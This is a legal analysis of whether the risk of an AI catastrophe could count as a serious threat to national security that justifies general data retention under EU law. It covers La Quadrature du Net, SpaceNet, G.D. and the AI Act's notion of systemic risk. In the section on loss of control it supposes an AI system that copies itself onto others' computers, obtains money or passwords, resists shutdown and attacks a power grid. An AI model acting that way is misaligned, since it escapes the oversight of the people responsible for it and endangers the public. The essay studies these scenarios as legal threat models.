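# Whether the risk of AI catastrophe can count as a serious threat to national security under EU data retention law

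## What EU law allows a state to make providers keep

Data retention means making telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications so that police or intelligence services can consult them later. The records are traffic and location data, which show who communicated with whom, when, for how long, from where and with what device, but not what anyone said or wrote. EU law forbids a member state to demand such records about everybody as a standing precaution. However, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), a dispute over French and Belgian legislation, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state may order companies to keep these records for all their users for a limited time if it can show that it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

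The Court of Justice of the European Union gave terrorism as its example of a serious threat to national security, but its wording is broader than that example, and a government that feared an AI catastrophe might try to rely on it. The government would first issue a certification, a formal finding that the state faces such a threat, and then a retention order specifying what companies must keep and for how long. Both the official drafting these documents and the judge reviewing them would have to start from the general law of retention.

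### What the records reveal

*Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, distinguishes three kinds of record. Subscriber data identify the customer by name, address, username or telephone number. Traffic data give the type, time, duration and recipient of a communication. Location data show where the device was, for example by the cell tower or Wi-Fi hotspot it used.

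*Towards new EU data retention rules*, by González Vidal and Mildebrath, reproduces the findings of a 2020 study for the European Commission that covered ten member states. Providers in all ten kept the date, time and duration of each communication, the recipient's identifiers, and the location where the communication began. Providers in eight kept records of missed calls, and providers in six kept the location where the communication ended.

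Such a list is revealing even without the content of the calls. If a phone is usually near one mast at night and another during working hours, a reader can infer its owner's home and employer. A few calls to an addiction clinic or a journalist reveal things the owner may have told no one.

Directive 2002/58, usually called the ePrivacy Directive, protects these records. Article 5(1) bars anyone other than the users from storing them, and the Court of Justice concluded that users may in principle expect their communications to stay anonymous and unrecorded unless they have agreed otherwise. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights supports this protection by guaranteeing respect for private life and communications (Article 7), protection of personal data (Article 8) and freedom of expression (Article 11).

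The Court treats keeping the data as an interference with Articles 7 and 8, whether or not the information is sensitive or anyone has suffered inconvenience. Retention is therefore an interference even if nobody reads the data. An authority that consults the data commits a separate interference, which needs its own justification. Retention also affects freedom of expression, because people may stop contacting others if they know that the state can trace their contacts. The Court mentioned whistleblowers and people with a duty of professional secrecy, and it considered the deterrent more serious the more data companies keep.

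Article 15(1) of the directive lets states restrict these rights for purposes that include national security, public security and the fight against crime. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to an aim that the EU recognises. For data retention, the Court requires strict necessity, meaning that no less intrusive measure would serve the aim as well.

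A government might argue that the Charter obliges it to have the records kept, because it must protect people from catastrophe. The French and Belgian courts raised a version of this argument when they asked about the right to security in Article 6. The Court answered in 2020 that Article 6 protects people against arbitrary detention by public authorities and does not oblige a state to take specific measures against particular offences. It accepted that other articles can create duties to protect life at home, bodily integrity and communications, and that these duties must be weighed with the other rights and interests at stake. Mildebrath and González Vidal, in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, regard it as unsettled whether such duties could ever require a state to set up data retention, and think this likely only in exceptional circumstances. A government worried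 about AI could cite these duties as a reason to act, but it would still have to prove the threat.

### From a general duty to a general ban

In 2006 the EU itself required general retention through its Data Retention Directive, which made providers keep all traffic and location data for between six months and two years, for use against serious crime. The Court annulled the directive in Digital Rights Ireland (2014). It accepted the aim but objected that the directive covered everyone, with no limit by time, place or person. The directive also set no proper limits on who could consult the data, did not adjust the storage period to the kind of data or its usefulness, and lacked rules on security and deletion.

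National retention laws remained in place after the EU's attempt to impose retention by directive failed. In Tele2 Sverige (2016) the Court held that states could not impose the same duty by their own statutes, at least for fighting crime. They could still order targeted retention, which sets objective limits on the people, places or periods covered. Several governments complained that the judgment had taken away an instrument they considered necessary for both national security and policing.

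That complaint led to the judgments of 6 October 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised two of that day's rulings in a press release, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020). In Privacy International, a British case, it held that a state may not make providers forward everyone's data in bulk to the intelligence services, even for national security. In La Quadrature du Net, it confirmed the ban on general and indiscriminate retention as a preventive measure but allowed an exception for a serious threat to national security. Data retained under that exception therefore stay with the companies until an authority has grounds to ask for them.

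### The ladder of aims

In La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice ranked the aims a state may pursue. A more important aim can justify a more serious intrusion. National security ranks above public security, which here means protection against serious disorder and danger that do not threaten the state or society as such.

| Aim | What a state may require of providers |
|---|---|
| National security, when the state faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable | General and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for a limited period; automated analysis of such data for all users; everything in the rows below |
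| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Targeted retention of traffic and location data; quick freeze; general retention, for a limited period, of the IP addresses from which people connect |
| Ordinary crime and public security in general | General retention of users' civil identity data, with no required time limit; since 2024 also IP addresses, under strict technical separation from other data |

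A quick freeze is an order requiring a provider to preserve data it already holds. According to the Court of Justice, a state may use it when a serious offence or an attack on national security has taken place, or there are reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The tools in the middle row matter for an AI certification because a judge applying the strict necessity test may ask why they would not have been enough. Governments have already raised objections to these tools in the debate on crime. *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), a summary of member states' views by the Council's Danish presidency, records the objection that police do not know in advance who will commit a crime, or where. It also records that providers' networks do not readily allow retention for one district only, and that criminals can move or use someone else's identity. The states accepted that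 the quick freeze is useful but called it reactive, since the provider may already have deleted the data when the order arrives. These are practical objections from the authorities that want the data, and the Court kept targeted retention as the rule for serious crime after considering criticism of its Tele2 Sverige judgment. The objections would carry more weight where the people behind a threat really are unknown.

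The ranking also limits later use of the data. An authority may consult retained data only for the aim that justified keeping them or for a more important one, so detectives investigating a fraud, or even a murder, could not consult records that companies keep because of an AI threat to national security. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a French mechanism that appears to let authorities freeze data which companies hold on national security grounds and then use them to investigate crime, and they point out that this conflicts with the Court's rule.

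The rules in the lower rows may soon change. In La Quadrature du Net II (2024), a case about online copyright infringement, the Court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight ordinary crime, provided that a "genuinely watertight separation" from other data prevents precise conclusions about anyone's private life. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser whose proposals do not bind the Court, proposed extending this approach to traffic and location data. *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case, which concerns a Belgian law of 2022. Under his proposal, states could require general retention of such data for all the purposes in the directive, if technical arrangements prevent any combined use of the different categories for the whole storage period. He found that the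 Belgian law failed this test because it imposed no such separation and let providers decide some of what they kept and for how long.

The judges were just beginning their deliberations when Szpunar delivered the Opinion. According to González Vidal and Mildebrath, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, had already taken the opposite view, that the reasoning on IP addresses cannot justify wider retention of other revealing data. If the Court followed Szpunar, a government could have records kept about everyone without certifying any threat. Those records would probably be less useful to it, though, because the separation would prevent investigators from combining the data to reconstruct a network of contacts. To have data kept in a form that allows this, a government would still have to rely on the national security exception.

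### The conditions of the exception

Paragraphs 137 to 139 of La Quadrature du Net contain the conditions that a retention order must meet. In plain terms they are these:

- The state has sufficiently solid grounds for considering that it faces a threat.
- The threat is a serious one to national security, and the state shows it to be genuine and present or foreseeable. How near "foreseeable" must be is a separate problem.
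- The order runs for a limited period, no longer than strictly necessary. The state may renew it if the threat persists, but each order needs a foreseeable end, and retention must not become systematic.
- Strict safeguards protect the data against abuse, under clear and precise rules.
- A court, or an independent administrative body with binding powers, can effectively review the order. It checks both that the threat exists and that the state has observed the other conditions.

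Ireland has a law roughly like this. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, only a High Court order on national security grounds can oblige Irish providers to keep telephone and internet metadata, and for no more than twelve months.

The Court of Justice of the European Union usually objects to general retention because it covers people whose conduct has no link with the aim that the state pursues. In paragraph 137, however, the Court held that under the exception the existence of the threat is capable, by itself, of connecting the data of all users with the protection of national security. A government with an AI certification would therefore not have to show that each user has anything to do with AI. But if a reviewing judge finds the proof of the threat inadequate, nothing else connects the retention order with the people whose data it covers.

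The Court also did not limit general retention to terrorism, which helps such a government. It allowed real-time collection of traffic and location data only for people whom the authorities have valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorist activities. It appears to have deliberately chosen the wider category of national security for general retention. This does not prove that AI risk belongs in that category, but it weakens the simplest objection, that the exception covers only terrorism.

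The Court of Justice held that a national court may not keep an unlawful general retention duty in force for a transitional period, and Szpunar repeated the point in 2026. A criminal court must also disregard evidence obtained through unlawful general retention if the accused cannot effectively comment on it, it belongs to a technical field unfamiliar to the judges, and it is likely to weigh heavily in the findings of fact.

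### Why EU law applies, and the plans to change it

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states. The Court of Justice has nevertheless held that the ePrivacy Directive applies to retention laws passed to protect national security, rejecting several governments' argument that Article 4(2) put those laws outside the directive. A retention law requires private companies to handle their customers' data in a certain way, and the directive governs how they handle it, whatever the state's reason for the requirement.

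A government cannot escape the Court's conditions by declaring AI risk a matter of national security, because that declaration makes the conditions apply. It would also gain little by addressing its order to other kinds of company. The Court applied the General Data Protection Regulation, instead of the directive, to hosting services and providers of access to online public communication services, and reached the same ban on general and indiscriminate retention.

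The Council of the European Union recorded that most member states want future EU legislation on data retention to exempt national laws on storing and consulting traffic and location data for national security, whichever authority asks for the data. If such an exemption were already in force across all the relevant EU legislation, a certification based on AI risk might not have to meet the test of La Quadrature du Net.

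Mildebrath and González Vidal explain, however, that states would probably have to write the exemption into the ePrivacy Directive and the general data protection rules as well as a new law. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so the fewer EU rules there are on the subject, the less the Charter covers. Even then, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, could examine national retention under the European Convention on Human Rights. Some scholars also expect the Court of Justice to bring retention back under the Charter on the ground that mass retention restricts the free movement guaranteed by the EU treaties, though others reject that argument. A similar attempt at an exemption was a major sticking point in the negotiations over an ePrivacy Regulation, and the Commission has since withdrawn that proposal.

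The Commission's new plan concerns access to data for law enforcement. It had meant to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and, if the results favoured legislation, to present a proposal by the end of June. By July it had published neither. González Vidal and Mildebrath describe the proposal's prospects as more uncertain than before because at least one influential member state has reservations. Justice ministers discussed data retention in Dublin that month. In the Irish news report *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention*, Cork Safety Alerts wrote that the ministers gave the Commission political direction on its "forthcoming proposal". The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Министрите на правосъдието от ЕС с позиция*, described the impact assessment as still in progress. For now, an official drafting a certification would have to work with the 2020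 conditions.

### Two ways in which AI could be the threat

The danger that such a certification would describe could take two different forms. One is weapons uplift, the added ability that an AI system gives a person or group to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. For example, a small group might want to release a pathogen but lack the laboratory experience to grow it. An AI system might supply the missing instructions and correct the group's mistakes. People would still form the intention and do much of the preparation, such as buying equipment, renting a room and talking to accomplices, and they would carry phones while doing it. This form of the threat is close to the terrorism that the Court considered, but AI changes how many people could carry out such an attack and how much damage they could do.

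The other form is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. A system might copy itself onto computers without their owners' consent, obtain money or passwords, and resist attempts to shut it down. Perhaps nobody, including the company that built the system, intended any of this. A certification would then have to describe a threat that may have no human perpetrator, and justify keeping a whole population's telephone records to counter it. Those records might still include people involved with the system, such as an engineer who helped it or a contractor who did not know it was paying them. But the link between the danger and the data is much less obvious than for a group planning an attack.

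The judgments above arose from disputes about intelligence gathering, terrorism, ordinary and serious crime, and copyright infringement. None required the Court to decide whether a danger from AI systems can support the exception. A government that wanted to use either form of the exception for that purpose would therefore have to argue from the general wording the Court used in 2020.

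## Whether an AI catastrophe is a matter of national security

An official drafting the certification must first classify the threat. If an AI catastrophe is only a danger to public security, the state cannot order general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, however good its evidence. The Court of Justice of the European Union distinguished national security from public security in paragraphs 135 and 136 of La Quadrature du Net. It tied national security to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It said the state's responsibility includes the "prevention and punishment of activities" that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and in particular activities, such as terrorism, that could directly threaten society, the population or the state itself. The court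 said such threats differ "by their nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of disturbances to public security, even serious ones.

An AI catastrophe would be serious enough almost by definition. The difficulty lies mostly in the word "activities".

### The definition phrase by phrase

The phrase "prevention and punishment of activities" easily covers weapons uplift. People still have to prepare the attack, so the police can interrupt their preparations and a criminal court can punish them. The AI system is a tool, so the certification would do better to name the attacks that AI makes possible than to name AI itself.

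Loss of control over an AI system fits the concept of a national security threat less well, because no court can sentence the system and its developer may have broken no law. A system that copies itself onto other people's servers is still engaged in an activity in the ordinary sense of the word.

An opponent of the certification would certainly cite a small change in the Court's wording to argue that national security does not cover loss of control over an AI. In 2020 the Court wrote that responsibility for national security "encompasses" prevention and punishment, which leaves room for other tasks, such as protecting the population from a danger for which nobody is to blame. In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022), known as SpaceNet, it described the objective as protecting the state and society "through" the prevention and punishment of activities.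 Read literally, the later wording excludes any other task. However, the Court presented it as something it had already held and gave no sign of wanting to narrow the definition, so the change is a weak basis for excluding loss of control.

The activities must be "capable of seriously destabilising" the fundamental structures of a country. This test concerns what the activity could do. The judge considers how probable the harm is separately, when deciding whether the threat is genuine and present or foreseeable. The Court joined the constitutional, political, economic and social structures with "or", so seriously destabilising one kind is enough. It did not mention a number of deaths. An explosion that kills a hundred factory workers leaves parliament, the courts and the banks working as before. A cyberattack that stopped all card payments for a month might meet the definition even if it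 killed few people.

AI help with making weapons therefore qualifies only in its graver forms. A nuclear device would qualify, as would an infectious agent that left hospitals and workplaces across the country without staff, but a homemade poison that could harm the people in one room probably would not. Loss of control also ranges in severity, from a system that steals computing time, which is a nuisance to its victims, to an unstoppable system that takes over communications, money and physical infrastructure. The latter would meet the destabilisation test more fully than any terrorist attack in Europe has.

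The phrase "directly threatening society, the population or the State itself" follows the words "in particular", so direct threats are the central case, but the wording does not quite exclude indirect ones. It might therefore cover a slower form of loss of control, in which ministries and companies hand so many decisions to AI systems that officials can no longer take them back. This could alter a country's political structures. But it involves no attack, no moment of danger and no single activity that the state could prevent, so a judge would probably find it too far from what the Court had in mind.

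Terrorism is only one example of a threat to national security. The ePrivacy Directive counts the state's economic well-being as part of state security when the activities relate to state security matters. Rojszczak (2021) observes in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* that security services look for threats at an early stage, and that these may concern economic interests or foreign intelligence. A threat can therefore qualify without resembling a terrorist attack. But spies and saboteurs are still human attackers, so the breadth of the category does not show that a threat can exist without one.

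### Whether there must be a human attacker

One argument for requiring human conduct is that the word "punishment" presupposes somebody who can answer for an act. The Court also contrasted threats to national security with crime and social disturbances, which are also things that people do. Data retention itself is better suited to human threats, because records of who called whom help mainly against people who communicate. Finally, if every hazard large enough to destabilise a country counted, the exception could leave little of the rule, because a government could justify keeping everyone's records by pointing to floods or solar storms.

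Some of these objections have good answers. Punishment need not be possible in every case. A foreign army's hackers obviously concern national security when they attack a state's ministries, even though the state cannot put them on trial while they stay in their own country. The definition also does not mention intent. Training an AI system and releasing it are human activities, and a legislature could punish a developer who did either recklessly. On this argument, the developer's conduct is the activity, and whatever the system does afterwards is a consequence of that conduct.

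A bolder argument is that the AI system's own behaviour can be the activity that threatens national security. If a system breaks into a hospital network, steals passwords and demands money, it is doing what human criminals do, and the hospital may be unable to tell the difference. It would be odd if the state lost its power to respond once investigators found that no person had given the order.

EU law on other subjects gives this side modest support. To restrict an EU citizen's free movement, a state must normally show that the person's own conduct is a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The Common Market Law Review's editorial *The passion for security in European societies* (2024) describes how the Court dropped the requirement of personal conduct in Fahimian (2017), a case on visas for foreign students, and accepted that a potential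 threat, judged on the whole situation, could justify a refusal. In retention law, likewise, the state must show that the threat is genuine but need not tie it to a named person's conduct. But although the Court in Fahimian did not require proof of past conduct, the potential threat still came from a person, because it concerned what the applicant might later do with her knowledge.

The table compares an AI catastrophe with a pandemic, a nuclear accident and an attack on the power grid to show what each argument implies. It assumes that every event is severe enough to destabilise a country. The answers are based on the wording of the definition, not on decided cases.

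| Event | If people must intend the harm | If any dangerous human activity is enough | If only the scale of the harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | No | No | Yes |
| Release of a pathogen by attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident at a nuclear power station | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on the power grid by a foreign state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on the power grid by an AI system outside human control | No | Yes, through the developer's or operator's conduct | Yes |

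Whether a catastrophe is a matter of national security evidently depends on its cause as well as its size, as a natural pandemic illustrates. Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive does not list public health among its purposes, and in SpaceNet the Court called the list exhaustive. The General Data Protection Regulation does list public health, but among other objectives of general public interest, in a separate entry from national security. The Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona (2020) in La Quadrature du Net reproduces both lists. A government that wanted everyone's records because of a natural pandemic would have to present it as a national security threat, although EU legislators had treated the two as different things. The government would not face this difficulty if attackers had released the same virus.

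A nuclear accident is a closer analogy to loss of control, because the company runs a hazardous process under a licence and wants no accident. If any dangerous activity were enough, every country with reactors would face a threat to national security for as long as they ran. The Court would almost certainly reject that, because in SpaceNet it distinguished such threats from a "general and permanent risk" and required sufficiently concrete circumstances. The circumstances would be more concrete if a reactor's operators had already lost control of the cooling system. By the same reasoning, the possibility that powerful AI systems might escape is too general to certify as a threat, but a particular system that its developer can no longer stop might be specific enough.

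A foreign state's attack on the power grid clearly falls within the definition. But the Court does not accept every concern about energy as a security matter. *The passion for security in European societies* gives examples from trade cases. In Hidroelectrica (2020), the Court refused to treat self-sufficiency and affordable prices as grounds of public security, and in Xella Magyarország (2023), it held that local supply of certain basic raw materials was not a fundamental interest of society. It was more receptive to security concerns in the OPAL case (2021), about a gas pipeline, which the editorial describes as involving crisis and genuine threats to critical infrastructure. These cases arose under other rules, but they suggest that the Court looks for an identifiable danger to something vital.

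An attack on the grid by an AI system that nobody controls would present such a danger. Engineers would see the same intrusions and failing substations as in an attack by a foreign state, and for the first few days they might not know which it was. This loss-of-control scenario has the best chance of qualifying, because the certification could describe particular hostile acts.

On balance, the more defensible reading is that the definition requires an activity but not a malicious one. This reading excludes natural disasters and fits the text, which does not mention intent. But if the developer's conduct is the threat, general data retention is harder for the government to justify. The authorities usually know who the developer is, so a judge will ask why they need the records of the whole population instead of those of one company's staff and suppliers. A state has a better answer if an AI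 system is already operating out of control on its networks and it does not know who is helping the system than if it is worried about a known laboratory.

### Why serious crime stays on the lower rung

SpaceNet concerned a German law that required telephone and internet companies to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The European Commission argued that states could treat particularly serious crime in the same way as a threat to national security. The Court rejected this argument because even the worst crime is a permanent feature of any society, whereas a threat to national security arises from specific circumstances. It added that equating them would create an "intermediate category" between national security and public security, and so allow the most intrusive measures for aims that do not justify them. The short storage periods did not make the German law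 acceptable, since even a few weeks of such data can show how a person lives.

AI-assisted fraud is therefore a poor basis for a certification. If criminals used imitated voices to empty thousands of bank accounts, the losses might be enormous, but even a steep rise in thefts would still be a rise in crime. The government would have to show a different kind of effect, for instance that fraud had frightened so many customers into withdrawing their savings that banks were about to fail. This is possible in principle because the Court included economic structures in its definition, but the evidence would have to concern the banking system rather than the victims' losses.

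A local attack with a weapon is harder to classify, because the Court's own example of a threat to national security is terrorism. If a man follows an AI system's instructions to make a toxic gas and releases it in a shopping centre to take revenge on a former employer, that is murder and a grave danger to public security. If a terrorist cell used the same gas as part of a campaign against the state, the case would look much more like the Court's example. In a student paper, *National Security, Privacy, and Possible Alterations in the Court of Justice*, Mollenkamp (2023) makes the fair complaint that the Court never explained which terrorist activities concern national security and which only public security.

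A sensible reading is that terrorism counts when it can seriously destabilise the country, because the example takes its meaning from the words before it. A campaign of attacks can do that even if each one kills few people. For weapons uplift, proof that AI helped somebody make a weapon would therefore not be enough. The certification would have to describe either a weapon that could cause harm on a national scale or a group with the means and the will to keep attacking.

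A government that loses the argument that an AI catastrophe is a matter of national security can still use the measures allowed against serious crime. In *Charting a New European Approach to Security and Data Protection* (2025), Svanberg, a former general counsel of the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, shares the member states' objection that targeted retention requires the police to know in advance who the criminals are or where they will act. The Court had already rejected that reading in SpaceNet. A state may target whole areas with high crime rates, as well as airports, stations and other places that many people visit. It may use other objective criteria too, as long as it does not reintroduce general retention. It may also order a quick freeze of data on people who are not suspects at the time. These measures are broader than Svanberg suggests, though his objection keeps some force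 for a group that plans its attack in ordinary flats and avoids the targeted places.

### Who decides what counts

Since national security is each state's own responsibility, a government might conclude that it can decide for itself whether an AI catastrophe is a matter of national security. State practice gives this view some support, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found in *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017) that member states do not use the term "national security" uniformly. The Court of Justice also accepts that states define their essential security interests and choose the measures to protect them.

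States have limited freedom to decide what counts as national security. According to the editorial *The passion for security in European societies*, La Quadrature du Net leaves it to the Court to define the term and set its outer limits. States have tried to treat road safety, energy supply, migration and ordinary crime as matters of public or national security, but the Court has insisted that they cannot decide the scope of such exceptions alone. In 2020 Hungary cited a loosely described external threat to justify registration duties for organisations with foreign funding, and the Court rejected the argument. The editorial also cites a 1985 remark by Spain's constitutional court that if every rule protecting people and property concerned public security, practically the whole legal system would.

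In practice, a government may declare that keeping advanced AI under human control is an essential interest of the state, and a court would have little reason to contradict it. But judges have the last word on whether a given danger to that interest meets the definition in paragraph 135, because that is a legal question. It is less clear whether national courts or the Court of Justice should decide it. Groussot and Petursson (2024) describe a continuing struggle over which of them controls the meaning of national security, public security and public order.

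Critics disagree about whether the Court leaves states too much room or too little. Mollenkamp, who wrote after several governments were found to have used spyware against their own citizens, thinks it leaves too much. He argues that without a substantive definition, a state can invoke national security as a formality. This overstates the problem, since paragraph 135 contains a definition. But the Court has never said how much destabilisation counts as serious, and a government could exploit that with AI, because experts disagree about how bad the outcome might be.

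Turmo (2021), in *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, worries more about national courts. When La Quadrature du Net returned to France, the government asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to declare that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The Conseil d'État declined but reserved the right to set EU standards aside where they conflict with French constitutional objectives such as security. Turmo objects that this lets national authorities define the security concern and then weigh it themselves before judges close to the executive. Rojszczak also thinks that the French court distorted EU law's protection of fundamental rights. An AI certification might well do better before such a court than before the Court of Justice, but it would be vulnerable if another national court referred the same point to the Court of Justice.

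Svanberg wants the Court to leave states a wide margin of discretion because he thinks only they fully understand the threats they face. He points out that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted bulk interception of communications if safeguards apply from start to finish. His argument is strongest for threats such as foreign spy networks, where secret intelligence matters. It is weaker for AI, because much of what a government knows about AI capabilities comes from developers, researchers and public tests, and a judge can examine that material too. Even a judge who deferred to the government on the facts would have to decide whether a threat without an attacker fits the definition of national security.

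### The AI Act's category of systemic risk

The EU has already legislated on much of what a certification would describe. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly as products on the European market, and it places special duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It does so because of what it calls systemic risk. A risk is systemic under the Act if it meets these conditions:

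- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the many products and services that build on a model.

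The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its preamble mentions both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and its examples include lower barriers to building weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further by requiring companies that sign its safety and security chapter to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

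Both forms of the threat therefore appear in official EU documents, and the EU legislature did not make human intent a condition of systemic risk. A government can cite this when an opponent calls loss of control science fiction, but not to show that the Act classifies the risk as a threat to national security. The Act refers to public security and society as a whole, and an opponent would reply that the legislature chose the language of public security, which ranks below national security.

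That reply is weaker than it looks, because the legislature had another reason to avoid the words "national security". Article 2(3) of the Act leaves the states' national security powers untouched and excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Having left national security to the states, the legislature was unlikely to specify which AI risks threaten it. The exclusion does not prevent a government from certifying a danger from a commercial chatbot, even though the Act regulates that chatbot. It also does not exempt the government from the ePrivacy Directive.

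Product regulation and national security can also concern the same object. EU law restricts the sale of chemicals that people can use to make explosives, but the security services still deal with those who misuse them to carry out bombings. The comparison fits well when people use AI to help them make weapons. It is less helpful when humans lose control of an AI system, because the product itself is then the source of the danger, as with a faulty reactor, and the usual response to a dangerous product is to make its manufacturer repair or withdraw it.

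The Act weakens the claim more in two other ways. A model can come under the duties on systemic risk because of its capabilities or the size of its training run, without any incident or hostile group. Systemic risk is therefore a standing property of a class of products, much like the general and permanent risk that the Court of Justice distinguished from threats to national security. The Act also provides measures that do not involve the public's communications. Developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, and the authorities can demand information from them. A judge applying the strict necessity test would ask what these duties leave undone. A government would have a good answer if thieves had already copied a dangerous model, because the developer could neither repair nor withdraw the stolen copy.

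## How real and how near the threat must be

An official who argues that an AI catastrophe is a matter of national security must also prove that the state faces the threat. With terrorism, a government can cite earlier attacks and the people who carried them out. With AI catastrophe, the official must prove the threat of a kind of harm that has never happened. The Court of Justice set a test in La Quadrature du Net and tightened it in 2022, but the test is in words, not numbers, and the Court has not said how probable the harm must be.

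### What the state has to prove

Paragraph 137 of La Quadrature du Net requires "sufficiently solid grounds for considering" that the state "is confronted with" a serious threat to national security. The threat must also be "shown to be genuine and present or foreseeable".

"Grounds for considering" is a lower standard than certainty. The state must be able to show a judge facts from which a careful person would conclude that the threat exists, but it does not have to prove that the harm will follow. A group that has bought explosives and chosen a target is a genuine and present threat even if the police will very probably stop it. Similarly, a government would not have to show that an AI catastrophe is more likely than not.

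The state bears the burden of proof, because the threat must be "shown". In its press release on the 2020 judgments, the Court of Justice of the European Union used the slightly stronger phrase "proves to be". The threat must be genuine whether it is present or foreseeable, so a government cannot avoid that condition by claiming that the danger lies in the future.

The Court's test treats seriousness and genuineness as separate conditions, and a great deal of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Supporters of a certification therefore cannot meet the test just by multiplying the probability of a harm by the deaths it would cause. Suppose that in a given year there is a one in a thousand chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills a million people in the country, and a one in ten chance of a bombing that kills fifty. The expected loss is 1,000 lives from the pandemic and 5 from the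 bombing. That may be a sensible reason to spend more on preventing the pandemic, but it does not show that the threat is genuine. If expected deaths were enough, a government could justify permanent retention with any danger that was large enough, however poor its evidence for the probability.

### A worldwide risk and a single state

The threat must confront "the Member State concerned", meaning the state that issues the order. This requirement is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, which people usually describe as a risk to the whole world. A Portuguese judge might reasonably ask how it threatens Portugal in particular.

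One answer is that a danger to every country is also a danger to Portugal. The Court of Justice did not require a state to be more exposed than its neighbours, and a pathogen released in another country could reach Lisbon within days. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in A and Others v United Kingdom (2009), which concerned the detention of foreign terrorist suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United Kingdom was the only state to suspend rights under the European Convention on Human Rights because of al-Qaeda, although other states also faced threats. The court accepted that each government could assess the danger to its own people, and that a state need not wait for disaster. It still found a violation, because the detention powers unjustifiably discriminated against foreigners. The case arose under a different treaty, so it supports the argument only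 by analogy.

However, if a description of the worldwide risk were enough, all 27 member states could issue the same order on the same evidence. General retention would then become the norm across the EU, which the Court of Justice has refused to allow. A certification therefore also needs to address the country's own situation. It might identify groups in the country that have tried to obtain biological materials, or hospitals and power companies whose software a particular AI system can break into. The state need not be the only target, but it should be able to explain how the danger would reach it.

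### Concrete circumstances and permanent risks

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) explained the standard more fully in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*. An Irish court had convicted a man of murder partly on telephone records, and he challenged the law under which providers had kept them. The Court refused to treat particularly serious crime as a threat to national security, and refused again in *SpaceNet* five months later.

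In paragraph 62 the Court said that such a threat must be "genuine and present, or, at the very least, foreseeable". This requirement "presupposes that sufficiently concrete circumstances have arisen" to justify general retention for a limited time. The Court distinguished such a threat from the "general and permanent risk" of serious disturbances or serious crimes.

The words "at the very least" make foreseeability the minimum, so a danger that is merely conceivable does not qualify. The tense of "have arisen" is just as important for AI, because it means that a government may rely on a prediction of future harm only if it bases that prediction on things that have already happened.

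A government might certify that AI systems are improving quickly and may one day help terrorists to make biological weapons. Even if this is true, the danger has no clear beginning or end, and the government could copy the same sentence into every renewal. The government might instead certify that thieves copied a particular model in March, that in tests the model had guided untrained people through most of the steps of making a nerve agent, and that in May the police found the model's instructions on an extremist group's laptop. A judge can check these circumstances, and they may change.

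A government could correctly object that the comparison in paragraph 62 excludes only the permanent risk of disturbances and crimes, and that an AI catastrophe is neither. It would still have to show concrete circumstances, because the Court had already required them for any threat to national security before it drew that comparison. The Court also wrote that retention must be "the exception and not the rule", and retention based on a risk that never ended would become the rule.

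Strict rules on who may consult the records do not make up for weak proof of a threat. In paragraph 47, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that even full compliance with the conditions for access cannot remedy the interference that general retention causes. A government that promised to open the records only after an AI attack would still need to prove the threat before ordering their retention.

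A general appeal to national security is not enough either. ERR News' *Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data* describes a claim by a businessman and a politician against Estonia, where a statute had for years required general retention. Tallinn Administrative Court accepted that the state may need certain communications data to protect national security, but held that this interest did not justify collecting the data of all users. It awarded each claimant €150,000. The court was reviewing a standing law rather than a certification of a particular threat, but a certification that cited only the importance of national security would have the same weakness.

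### The same formula for air passengers

In June 2022, two months after the Irish judgment, the Court used the formula outside telecommunications. Ligue des droits humains concerned the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking details such as names, itineraries and payment information to national authorities. The directive covers flights into and out of the EU, and lets states extend the system to flights within the EU, as Belgium had done.

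The Court held that a state may include all flights within the EU only if it has sufficiently solid grounds to believe it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. As in La Quadrature du Net, the decision must be limited in time and open to independent review, and the threat alone can link all travellers' data to the aim of fighting terrorism. Without such a threat, the state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports where it has indications that justify the checks.

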